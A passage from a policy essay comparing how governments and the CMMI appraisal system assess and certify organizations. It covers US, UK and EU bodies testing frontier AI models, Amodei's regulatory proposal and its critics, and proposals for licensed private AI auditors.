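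The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. Secrecy makes this worse, because a developer whose model narrowly qualified couldn't easily challenge a definition it wasn't allowed to read. Some secrecy is still reasonable, because a detailed public test could help attackers.

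The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already do classified work for the Pentagon, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement is fairly close to a defense assessment. An extra assessor would take up some of those 30 days, but the centers already have the staff and secure buildings.

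The White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a developer was following it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the US center.

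The government gave the institute no legal power to demand a model or block a release, so it depends on the goodwill of developers, as the US center does. It has still had early access to important models. In late 2024, the institute and the US center jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models.

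This is decent evidence that a government can hire people who can test frontier models, and that developers will give them access. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. A developer can ignore a voluntary assessor's advice, and an assessor that knows this may prefer to raise problems privately and keep its access.

### How the EU assigns "systemic risk"

The European Commission has the legal powers that the American and British bodies lack. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can have "systemic risk", meaning roughly that it is among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. This is a single threshold rather than a ladder of levels.

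The process starts with arithmetic. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Developers often estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold. A model half that size, trained on the same text, would fall below it.

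A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notification may be due before the model is finished.

The developer can include an argument that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks, even though it used that much computing. For example, the model might have turned out mediocre. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps the status.

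The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, and the Act presumes a large market impact once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

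The main proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, contained no changes to these steps. It was mostly about delaying other parts of the law, such as the rules for high-risk uses of AI.

A computing threshold makes the assessor's job much easier. A developer knows how much computing it used, and the Commission can check that number against records, whereas design intent under J3016 is partly known only to the engineers. But the amount of computing doesn't measure danger. As training methods improve, a new model below the threshold could be better at cyberattacks than an older one above it. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after someone has noticed it.

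A developer whose model has this status must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. So the developer still does most of the assessment, and the Commission's AI Office reviews it. Developers that sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice send the office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the EU market.

If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allowed the Commission to start using these powers on August 2, 2026, so there is almost no record of their use yet. The powers apply mainly to models on the EU market, and a model used only inside the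 company that developed it may not be covered.

The AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they also work on matters such as research funding and industrial policy. That year it issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside contractors to help it evaluate dangerous capabilities. It doesn't seem to have published a test of a named frontier model.

| Body | Power over developers | Access to unreleased models | Resources | Published tests |
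|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI) | None | By voluntary agreement | $10 million a year | Several, but none lately |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | None over developers that don't take part | Up to 30 days, for covered models | Secret | None, because the benchmark is classified |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | By voluntary agreement | About $80 million a year | Yes, including joint tests with the US center |
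| EU AI Office | Can demand access, fine developers and order a model's withdrawal | Mainly developers' reports | More than 125 staff in 2025, many on other work | Apparently none of a named model |

The British institute has the strongest testing record but none of the power held by the AI Office, which has hardly any testing record. No government has combined the two, an arrangement that would look much like the Pentagon's for its largest programs.

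### Which tests a government should run itself

A government doesn't have to do all of this work. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, 2024) draws on nine auditing regimes to recommend how to divide it. The recommended division depends on the risk of the technology, the sensitivity of the information an assessor would see, and the cost of verifying a company's claims.

On those criteria, public bodies should take a direct part in the tests that matter most for safety, especially white-box tests, in which the assessor can examine a model's inner workings, and gray-box tests, which give partial access. Private firms could handle black-box tests, in which the assessor only sends the model requests and reads its answers. They could also audit a company's security and management, since other industries already have auditors for that. Public officials would oversee these firms.

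A company may be more willing to open up a model to a few government employees with security clearances than to a firm that also works for its competitors. Government review makes less sense where the government can't hire the right people. Stein suggests that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU might need hundreds of auditing staff, as in nuclear safety. The US center's whole budget is far too small to pay for that many.

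### Amodei's proposal

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed giving governments a much larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation and rejected a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *AI*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) describes how most of the principles would work. Developers would have to assess each frontier model's risks when they started training it or using it internally, rather than only before selling it. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached capability thresholds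 without adequate safeguards. The remaining principle is a compulsory wait before a new model can help build the next one.

The government could block a training run as well as a release. That would create the missing milestone decision authority, and Parekh calls the combined effect close to a license to train. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to keep these decisions from being arbitrary or secret. That standard would be hard to meet with the NSA's classified ratings.

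In October, Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR published findings the next month.

The comparison with bank examiners drew criticism when Amodei first made it, in September. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and law school dean at the University of Wyoming, pointed out that examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or force out its managers. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill argued that evaluators look like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Her comments to CNBC appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026).

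The November proposal addresses much of this, because a government agency could then act on what the evaluators found. It doesn't address Hill's other point, that bank examiners have real power and still failed to prevent major collapses. Critics often accused the examiners afterward of having grown too close to the banks. An evaluator who spends years inside Anthropic could also grow too close to the company, even if the government paid their salary.

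### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would get rules that suit them. He wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab has only one family of models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

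Sacks is right about fixed costs. A company with thousands of employees can assign fifty to write risk assessments, which a company of twenty can't do. Hill made a similar point about banks, where constant supervision may strengthen large firms and make it harder for small ones to enter. The proposal also comes from the head of a company that could comply more easily than most.

Amodei's requirements are for frontier models, so whether they cover small custom ones depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. The EU's computing threshold already leaves out most small models. Exempting them carries a risk, since VandeHei and Allen report that AI safety advocates have long warned that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards. If an agency runs the tests with public money, as the British institute does, a startup doesn't face the same bill as for a private audit, although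 it would still have to write the risk assessments.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval regime, Constantin reported in September in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Under his approach, nobody would have to assign a level in advance. A developer would decide for itself how careful to be, and a court could order it to pay damages if it had been careless.

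Amodei wants to keep liability too. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. That fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to shield itself would normally ask for the opposite. The disagreement is over whether lawsuits are enough. A court can award compensation after an injury, but a developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe might owe far more than it could pay.

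## The certified appraiser: how a CMMI maturity rating is made

CMMI grew out of the US Department of Defense's need to judge the companies that write its software. Microsoft's *CMMI Principles and Values* traces it to a 1991 model intended to help the department understand costly failures in its software projects. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed the model, and assessments based on it helped determine whether a company was fit for government contracts.

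In October 1999 Jacques Gansler, the department's head of acquisition, required every contractor writing software for the largest programs to undergo an evaluation. His memo, reprinted in ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025), set level 3 as the goal. A contractor that fell short needed a plan, approved by the program manager, for fixing its deficiencies.

Waina (2003), in *What is an appraisal and why do I need one?*, warned that CMMI had no certifying body, so anyone should claim only that a particular team had reached a rating under certain conditions. Carnegie Mellon later moved CMMI to the separate CMMI Institute, which ISACA bought in 2016. According to CMMI Institute's *CMMI Stewardship*, the institute is now the only body that may affirm a rating.

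### Setting the scope and drawing the sample

An organization that wants a maturity level first names a sponsor, who must have the authority to bind it legally. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal: Sponsor Role and Responsibilities* (2025), the sponsor hires a licensed partner firm, and a certified lead appraiser working under that firm runs the appraisal. The sponsor also provides the money and staff time but can't sit on the appraisal team. A buyer can pay for an appraisal of one of its suppliers, in which case it has to name a sponsor too.

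The sponsor and the lead appraiser agree on a target level and on the "organizational unit", the part of the company the team will examine. *How much of our company has to be ML 2* (2007), a blog post by an appraiser, notes that an entire company rarely reaches a level. The sponsor and lead appraiser also choose subjects, such as software development or security. Each subject brings in a set of practice areas, which are groups of related practices, such as those for estimating work or managing risk.

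The lead appraiser then sends the CMMI Institute a list of the unit's projects. For each project and practice area, the list shows whether the project has started that kind of work, will do it later or never will. Marking a weak project as never doing the work could keep it out of the sample, but the CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020) warns that this can put the target level at risk. The institute's staff also look for implausible entries, such as a project listed as having designed a product but not yet checked anything.

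The institute's computer system selects projects at random and assigns practice areas to each, so the team may examine one project's planning and another's testing. Before CMMI version 2.0 introduced this system, organizations had more say over which projects an appraiser saw. Campo (2012) showed that under one earlier version of the method, the number of projects per appraisal clustered at three.

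Random sampling makes it harder to show an appraiser only the best work, but the lead appraiser can still influence which sample is used. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal: Random Sample Generation Policy* (2025) lets the lead appraiser reject the first two samples but not the third. Suppose a unit has ten projects, one of them badly run, and each sample contains four. The bad project has a 40% chance of appearing in any one sample but only about a 6% chance of appearing in all three, so a lead appraiser who wanted to avoid it would usually succeed. The safeguard therefore depends partly on the appraiser's honesty and on the institute's checks.

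CMMI Institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023) requires the lead appraiser to accept a sample at least 30 days before the examination begins. This gives everyone time to collect documents, but it also lets a project tidy messy records before they are examined.

### How the team reaches a level

The team looks for evidence in the form of "artifacts", which are things the work has produced, such as plans, test records and databases, and "affirmations", which are what employees tell the team about how they work. Both must come from people who currently do that work, and the sponsor is responsible for ensuring the documents are the organization's own and not a consultant's. CMMI Institute's *Working with Consultancies* (2018) says the team has to confirm that employees follow the processes in "a constant and reliable manner", so a process manual alone isn't enough.

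The team then judges each practice. The appraiser's column *What do the "Characterizations" in a CMMI Appraisal Mean?* (2025) compares the main judgments to college grades:

- "fully met" is an A
- "largely met" is a B, for a sound practice with some room for improvement
- "partially met" is a D, for a practice with major holes
- "doesn't meet" is an F

An organization can still get its level with some practices rated "largely met". A partially met practice usually prevents this, and an unmet one nearly always does. If a project hasn't reached the relevant stage, the team can record "not yet" for it, and the result then depends on the other projects in the sample.

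The maturity level follows from these judgments by rule. Process Group's *Changes in CMMI V3* explains that, since version 3, an organization reaches maturity level 2 only if every practice area is at capability level 2. A capability level is the same kind of score for a single practice area. Maturity level 3 likewise requires capability level 3 in every practice area. The weakest practice area therefore limits the whole rating.

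The lead appraiser presents the findings to the sponsor and sends the results to the CMMI Institute. ISACA's *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations* reminds appraisers that the results must include the judgments for each sampled project and the strengths and weaknesses behind them. The organization can't advertise the level or use it in a bid until the institute accepts the appraisal. Acceptance mostly means that a qualified team followed the method and submitted its data. The institute's staff normally don't repeat the interviews or judge the practices again.

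### Who sits on the team

A full appraisal needs at least four people, including the lead appraiser, and some of them can be employees of the organization they are rating. The minimum was also four under the method used in 2009, when *Appraisal Team Size* (2009) answered a company of 40 people that wanted to combine three of its own staff with one outside leader. That team met the minimum, but the reply suggested adding more outsiders. Teams today still mix insiders and outsiders.

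Employees on the appraisal team know where to find the evidence and can explain what an unfamiliar document is for. They also stay after the appraiser leaves, so they can help fix whatever the team found. The problem is that they are grading their colleagues, in an appraisal their employer usually wants to pass.

The team has to agree on each judgment, so three employees can't outvote a lead appraiser who thinks a practice has failed. But the lead appraiser can't overrule them either, and if the team can't reach consensus, the appraisal ends without a rating. A lead appraiser who has spent weeks on the job may feel some pressure to compromise.

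Team members also need training and a minimum amount of experience, and the lead appraiser is responsible for checking both. CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Teams* describes an appraisal in which a consultancy working for the organization supplied the team members. The members reported more than 25 years of combined experience in the field, but when an auditor met them, most were very young and unlikely to have it.

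### An invented example: one weak practice area

Suppose a hypothetical company that writes software for hospitals wants to reach level 3. The appraisal covers 20 practice areas, and three projects are in the random sample for the estimating area. Put simply, one of that area's level 3 practices is to base estimates on data from the organization's past projects.

The company has a good database of past projects and a written procedure for using it. On the first project, the appraisal team finds estimates calculated from the data. On the second, the manager says in an interview that she relied on her own experience, and the files contain no calculation. On the third, the estimate exactly matches the price in the sales contract, which was written before the estimate.

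The team agrees that the practice is only partially met, so estimating doesn't reach level 3. The company therefore misses maturity level 3 even though the other 19 practice areas reach it, because the rating isn't an average.

If the second project alone had gone wrong, the team might have rated the practice "largely met" and the company could have received its level. The last step is mechanical, but it depends on the team's judgment of how much two careless estimates matter.

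Since the company missed narrowly, the lead appraiser can recommend a second attempt, called an action plan reappraisal. If the CMMI Institute agrees, the company must finish the reappraisal within four months of the end of the first appraisal. This deadline may be hard to meet, because the company must show new estimates and may not start a new project in time.

### Which appraisals give a rating, and for how long

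The appraisal in the example is a benchmark appraisal, the fullest of the four kinds that CMMI Institute's *Types of CMMI Appraisals* describes.

| Appraisal | Purpose | Smallest team, with leader | Gives a rating? | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Full examination against a target level | 4 | Yes | 3 years |
| Sustainment | Check that the organization has kept its level | 2 | Yes | 2 years |
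| Action plan reappraisal | Second attempt after a narrow miss | Same as before | Yes | Same as before |
| Evaluation | Practice run or search for improvements | 1 | No | Does not apply |

The CMMI Institute recommends an evaluation appraisal as a first step. It is cheaper and more flexible, and a bad result does not harm the organization's reputation.

Ratings had no fixed expiry date until version 1.2 of CMMI introduced a three-year limit, according to Defense AT&L's *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007). Before that, people had to decide for themselves when a result was out of date.

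An organization can extend its rating with up to three consecutive sustainment appraisals, as long as the institute accepts each one before the previous rating runs out, so it could go almost nine years between benchmark appraisals. A sustainment appraisal covers only part of the original scope and takes its sample from projects that the team examined in the benchmark appraisal. Sustainment appraisals are a reasonable way to save money if an organization changes slowly, but a company can replace most of its staff and tools in nine years.

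### What buyers can find out

The CMMI Institute publishes ratings in an online register and removes them when they expire. Each listing identifies the organization and its sponsor. An organization that publishes its result can also display a mark showing its level, the part of the CMMI model that the appraisal covered, a reference number and the expiry date.

Publishing an appraisal result is optional. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal: Appraisal Publication Policy* (2025), the lead appraiser and the sponsor sign a disclosure statement about the appraisal and can each say whether the institute may publish the result. The partner firm can also ask the institute to take a listing down, and the listing can stay down indefinitely. The register contains most of the appraisals that led to a rating, but by design it doesn't show which organizations tried for a level and failed.

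ISACA advises buyers to ask the supplier for the disclosure statement, the team's final findings and a report on the organization's performance, as well as the mark. It also tells them to check which division earned the rating, since it may belong to an unrelated part of the company. Gansler's 1999 memo had already dealt with this by requiring an evaluation of the business unit that would do the work.

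### What a rating is worth

A rating is valuable mainly because a trained outsider led the appraisal, using the same method as every other lead appraiser. A buyer comparing a supplier in Texas with one in India can't spend weeks inside each. If both have a current level 3 for the same subject, the buyer knows that appraisers looked for the same practices in both and found no serious gaps in the work they sampled. If suppliers rated themselves, each would interpret the definitions in its own way, and a cautious company could look worse than a boastful one.

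An outsider can also do this job without being a better engineer than the people being rated. The team mostly checks whether staff do what they say they do, and documents and interviews are fairly good evidence of that.

Buyers could trust the comparison more easily if they could read the method. The CMMI Institute controls access to the document that defines it. Lead appraisers may briefly show parts of the document on a screen during an appraisal but can't hand any of it over. As a result, a buyer who reads a team's findings may struggle to tell whether the team applied the rules correctly.

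ISACA argues that the method also improves results. Between 2019 and 2023, 13,925 appraised organizations reported 50,666 objectives, such as fewer defects or better productivity, and achieved 86% of them. The appraisal teams validated the improvements, but the organizations chose their own objectives. The analysis also covers only approved appraisals. It has no comparison group, and companies without CMMI may achieve most of their objectives too.

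A more basic objection is that the rating describes how a sampled unit works and doesn't directly measure the quality of what that unit makes. A team can follow a careful process and still build bad software, perhaps because it misunderstood a hard problem, while a brilliant but disorganized team can build good software.

A California case shows what an appraisal can and can't find. Deloitte Consulting was building a case management system of about 6 million lines of code for the state's courts. Deloitte had used CMMI-based processes since the project began in 2007, but serious quality problems emerged around the end of 2009 and delayed the project by about a year. The courts' administrative office wanted an independent view of whether significant problems remained. Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011) gives the findings of a four-person team that spent five days on site.

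The team found that the project had set limits for its progress measurements but wasn't actively using them to trigger corrections. It also found that because the project lacked formal milestone reviews early on, problems had carried over into later phases, where they cost more to fix. These findings help explain how the product got into trouble and what might go wrong next, but the courts needed people to test the software to find out how many defects were left in the code.

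The same limit applies to CMMI's Artificial Intelligence Maturity view, which has its own appraisal and certified lead appraisers. ISACA's *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026* reports that the pilot evaluated IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation. Even if a company got a good result, a customer would still have to test its AI system to find out whether it gives dangerous answers.

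## Who certifies and checks CMMI lead appraisers

A buyer who relies on a CMMI rating is relying mostly on the lead appraiser. The lead appraiser can reject two random samples, vouches for the appraisal team's qualifications and must agree to every judgment. ISACA's CMMI Institute decides who may be a lead appraiser, reviews appraisal results and disciplines appraisers who break the rules.

### Becoming a lead appraiser

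A licensed partner firm must sponsor each candidate for lead appraiser. The CMMI Institute requires at least eight years' experience in the field the candidate wants to appraise, such as product development. The candidate must also have spent at least three years applying or interpreting the CMMI model, have a year's experience of presenting information to others, and have served on two appraisals in the two years before training. Two of the required courses cost $5,000 and $10,000. Candidates also take exams, and ISACA (2024) set a new pass mark for each after version 3 of CMMI came out.

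In the last step, the candidate leads a real appraisal while an observer watches. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certification: Benchmark Appraisal Observation Policy* (2025), the institute picks the observer, and candidates can't request a specific one. The appraisal must be a full benchmark appraisal, with a target of level 3 in at least one subject, and include at least five days of examining the organization. If the unit being appraised has more than 50 full-time staff, the team must interview at least 12 people. The candidate can't belong to the unit or have helped create its processes, and the sponsor shouldn't be one of the candidate's managers.

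The observer doesn't join the team but can ask for the organization's documents to check how the candidate interpreted a practice area. If the organization refuses, the observation can't go ahead. Afterward, the team members and the sponsor send in feedback forms, the institute reviews the appraisal, and its quality staff have to approve the observer's final report before the certification begins.

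This is a fairly demanding test of whether someone knows how to run an appraisal, but it is weaker evidence of how they will behave two years later, when no observer is present and the client badly wants level 3.

### The extra certification for levels 4 and 5

An ordinary lead appraiser can't lead an appraisal that targets level 4 or 5. Organizations at those levels manage their work with statistics, and an appraiser who doesn't understand statistics can mistake a nearly meaningless chart for good evidence.

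CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality: Audit Policy* (2025) lists using specification limits in place of control limits as a typical mistake. Control limits come from the organization's own data and show the range its process normally produces. Specification limits show what the customer will accept. Suppose a company usually finds between 2 and 6 defects in every thousand lines of new code, and its contract allows 10. If a project suddenly finds 9, something has changed, and a level 4 organization should investigate. A company that watches only the contract limit would do nothing, and a poorly trained appraiser might still give it level 4.

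To get the high maturity certification, a lead appraiser must have led at least five full appraisals and served on the team for at least two at level 4 or 5, according to CMMI Institute's *Certified High Maturity Lead Appraiser Certification*. The appraiser also needs two years of recent experience with these methods and must complete two courses, then take a $500 entrance exam followed by a $2,500 oral exam. Two examiners conduct the oral exam, which usually takes two to two and a half hours (CMMI Institute's *High Maturity Lead Appraiser Oral Exam*).

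The Software Engineering Institute, which ran CMMI at the time, introduced this certification in 2006. Hayes (2006), the institute's quality manager, reported in *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals* that 66 of the first 84 applications had passed. Of the 18 people who failed, 13 appealed and 9 succeeded, so 89% got through this stage, though they still faced an oral exam. The institute sent everyone it rejected a more detailed set of questions, so the high success rate on appeal may be due more to the form than to the applicants.

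A year later, the institute was still having trouble with these ratings. Its rules required lead appraisers to link an organization's statistics to its business goals "to prevent the granting of high maturity ratings for trivial improvements". *Appraisal Program Quality Report* (Hayes, 2007) listed common faults in appraisers' submissions, including not mentioning business goals at all.

### Staying certified

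A certification lasts three years. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certified Lead Appraiser and Instructor Renewal Policy* (2025) requires appraisers to earn credits for renewal, including at least 50 for continuing education and community work and at least 8 in each subject they cover. Leading appraisals also earns credits, but only if the appraiser submits the results within 30 days.

Appraisers who let a certification expire for less than a year have to retake an exam, pay the support fees they missed and plan how to make up their credits. After more than a year, they must repeat the whole certification process, including the observed appraisal. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Certification: CMMI Lead Appraiser and Instructor Recertification Policy* (2025) also makes a certification inactive if the partner firm stops sponsoring the appraiser. A firm that found one of its appraisers too strict could therefore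 put that person out of work, at least until another firm sponsored them.

### Reviews and audits

The institute's quality staff review each appraisal before accepting it, normally within 30 days. They work mainly from the submitted record, which lets them catch some problems. They have rejected appraisals that included projects closed or inactive for more than six months, according to CMMI Institute's *Appraisal Project and Organizational Support Function Eligibility*. They have also seen several cases in which an organization gave the lead appraiser documents that belonged to someone else. But the record might not reveal that a team had been generous in rating a weak practice "largely met".

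The CMMI Institute also collects feedback forms on appraisals. These should help identify appraisers who were rude or disorganized, but they probably help less with lenient ones. A sponsor who has just received level 3 and the team members who work for that sponsor have little reason to report leniency. An outside team member is the most likely to report it.

An audit goes further. The institute selects some appraisals at random and others because of complaints, odd patterns or conflicting data, and it pays particular attention to levels 4 and 5. The CMMI Institute uses three kinds of audit for appraisals:

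- an interview with the lead appraiser about a specific concern
- a review of the documents behind the judgments
- an intensive audit, in which the auditor either watches the whole appraisal or reconstructs it afterward

The auditor must be a certified lead appraiser in the same subject, with ten years in that role or equivalent experience, and needs the extra certification to audit level 4 or 5. The auditor's report gives a recommendation on whether the organization deserved its level, and a second expert reviews the report. The institute pays for the audit unless the sponsor asked for it. Some auditors are ISACA employees and others are contractors. The contractors know the work well, but they may come from a fairly small profession in which an auditor could later compete or work with the appraiser they audited.

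Auditors can ask a lead appraiser for a passport, airline ticket or hotel bill as proof of travel, presumably to check that the appraiser visited the organization. While an audit into a quality or ethics concern is open, the institute may also delay other appraisals from the same appraiser and partner firm, which gives the firm a reason to care about the appraiser's conduct.

The stated purpose of these audits has changed. In 2007 Hayes announced more on-site audits and wrote that their goal was to assure quality, not to mentor. Under the current policy, audits are virtual unless the institute agrees otherwise, and their stated goal is mentoring and improving appraisals, though they are also used to investigate complaints. An appraiser may be more open with a mentor than with an inspector, but an auditor on a video call sees only what people choose to show on camera.

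### Conflicts of interest, complaints and penalties

Lead appraisers must follow ISACA's *CMMI Code of Professional Conduct* (2024). It forbids them to predict a level before or during an appraisal, coach employees to mislead the team, or create documents that the organization doesn't use. They should avoid conflicts of interest where possible, and must disclose any that remain, record them in the appraisal plan and reduce their effect.

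The difficult cases involve consulting. In 2007 Hayes thought it clear that people shouldn't appraise their own work, but left open how much coaching or training someone could give an organization before losing objectivity. The 2024 code doesn't set a limit and relies on disclosure instead. Disclosure works only if whoever reads it is willing to object, and the client who hired the appraiser may be happy with the conflict.

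Anyone can complain, even anonymously, about an appraiser, a partner firm or a sponsor. If the complaint has merit, CMMI Institute investigates and chooses a penalty by scoring the intent, the severity and the number of similar violations. Its *CMMI Quality: Corrective Action Policy* (2025) lists "granting inflated maturity or capability levels" among the violations. Penalties start with a warning or coaching. Probation usually lasts three to six months, and the appraiser can keep working during it, typically with a mentor. Suspension stops the appraiser's work for a set period, and decertification is permanent. The institute can also reject the appraisal, and the lead appraiser then has to explain why to the sponsor.

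Appraisers given probation or a harsher penalty can appeal once. They can argue that the penalty was too severe, that the institute got important facts or rules wrong, or that an auditor didn't follow the audit process. According to CMMI Institute's *Appeals*, ISACA added this procedure after hearing from its partners.

The last stage is a panel of five. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI Quality: Complaints and Corrective Action Appeals Policy* (2025), the institute appoints three members and the CMMI community elects the other two. At least one elected member must be present for a vote, but the three appointed members can outvote the two elected ones. The institute's chief executive can also overrule the panel if a committee of executives and lawyers refers the case.

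These appeals mostly protect appraisers from overly strict decisions, because the policy allows appeals only against penalties of probation or above. If the institute dismisses a buyer's complaint about an inflated rating, the buyer cannot appeal, so decisions that are too lenient are harder to correct.

### The missing figures

The CMMI Institute doesn't appear to publish how many appraisals it rejects, ratings it revokes or appraisers it sanctions. Its *Our Commitment to Quality* gives the average review time, updated weekly, which is mostly useful to partner firms waiting for a result. Hayes's two reports described the Software Engineering Institute's checks but didn't count rejections or sanctions either.

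An outsider can't easily work out the figures by watching the public directory of appraisers, because a name disappears whether the certification expires, the appraiser gives it up, the institute takes it away or a partner firm withdraws its sponsorship.

This makes it hard to reach a firm verdict on the system. Few rejections could mean that appraisers are careful or that reviewers rarely look closely. A count of all failed audits would also be hard to interpret, because audits prompted by complaints should find more problems than the average appraisal has. The most useful figure would be the share of randomly audited appraisals in which the auditor disagreed with the level. If that share were 2%, a buyer could mostly trust a level 3 rating, but at 20% a sensible buyer would want to visit the supplier. The institute already removes names from the audit lessons it presents at conferences,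 so it could probably publish this share without exposing anyone.

### ISACA's position

ISACA owns the CMMI model. Through the CMMI Institute, it sells training, certifies the appraisers, licenses the firms they work for, accepts or rejects their results and judges complaints about them. Partner firms pay it support and usage fees. If ISACA found that many lead appraisers were inflating levels, it would be faulting its own courses, exams and earlier decisions to accept those ratings. It would also be telling thousands of customers that the ratings they advertise on their websites might be unreliable.

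Other kinds of certification separate these roles. For example, ISO writes ISO 9001, a widely used standard for quality management, but doesn't certify anyone. A certification firm audits a company and issues the certificate. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, then checks the certification firm by reading its files and watching some of its audits. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, bars them from offering consultancy or the certification services they accredit. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under agreements to recognize each other's work.

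| Job | CMMI rating | Accredited ISO 9001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | ISACA | ISO |
| Examining the organization | Lead appraiser and team | Certification firm |
| Making the result official | CMMI Institute | Certification firm |
| Authorizing and checking the assessor | CMMI Institute | Accreditation body |
| Checking whoever authorizes the assessor | No separate body | Other accreditation bodies |

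Partner firms carry out CMMI appraisals, so the CMMI Institute isn't quite an accreditor that runs its own certification business. But it decides whether each rating becomes official, which makes it more deeply involved in individual results than an accreditation body would be.

That involvement has advantages. The institute reviews every appraisal that could lead to a rating, whereas an accreditation body checks only a sample of a certification firm's work. Because the institute also writes the model, it can change the training or the rules when its auditors keep finding the same mistake. Separating the roles doesn't remove the financial tie, since certification firms pay the accreditation bodies that oversee them.

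ISACA can also cite several safeguards against bias from its own interests. It appoints the observers, and a second expert reviews each audit. It keeps the usage fee even when it rejects an appraisal, although a disappointed customer may not come back. Its broadest defense is that it has to protect the CMMI brand, because buyers would stop asking for ratings if they stopped believing them.

I see no reason to dismiss that last argument, but it holds only if buyers can tell when ratings have become unreliable, and they don't have the figures to do that.

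The complaints process has a more specific gap. The institute describes its conduct code as covering ISACA's employees, but CMMI Institute's *CMMI Complaint Intake Form* excludes complaints against them and directs people to customer support instead. A lead appraiser who thought a reviewer had approved a competitor's inflated rating could use this process to complain about the competitor but not about the reviewer. ISACA could fix this without giving up any of its businesses by sending complaints about its employees, and the final stage of appeals, to people it neither employs nor appoints.

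## Licensed private auditors for frontier AI

No private auditor is yet licensed to assign levels to frontier AI models. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would create something close to the CMMI arrangement, in which private experts examine an organization and a higher body can bar those who do it badly. One proposal is now a bill before Congress.

### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. Outside auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need "deep, secure access to non-public information" for both tasks, because many of the important details are confidential and take an expert to interpret.

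An audit would cover the whole company, including its hardware, its software, and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors who tested only the models on sale could miss a more capable one that the company uses internally, or poor security that would let a thief copy it. Auditors would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

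These auditors would interview staff and read internal records, as a CMMI appraisal team does. Unlike that team, they would also test what the organization makes. They could ask to see a model's inner workings, how the developer trained it and how the developer divides its computing power. To protect its secrets, the developer could show the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises. It could correct factual errors in the report but not influence the conclusions. The developer's board would get the full report, and the public might get a redacted one.

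Some of the paper's more than 40 contributors work for organizations that could do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. These contributors have a stake in more auditing, but they also know better than most people how such tests work in practice.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

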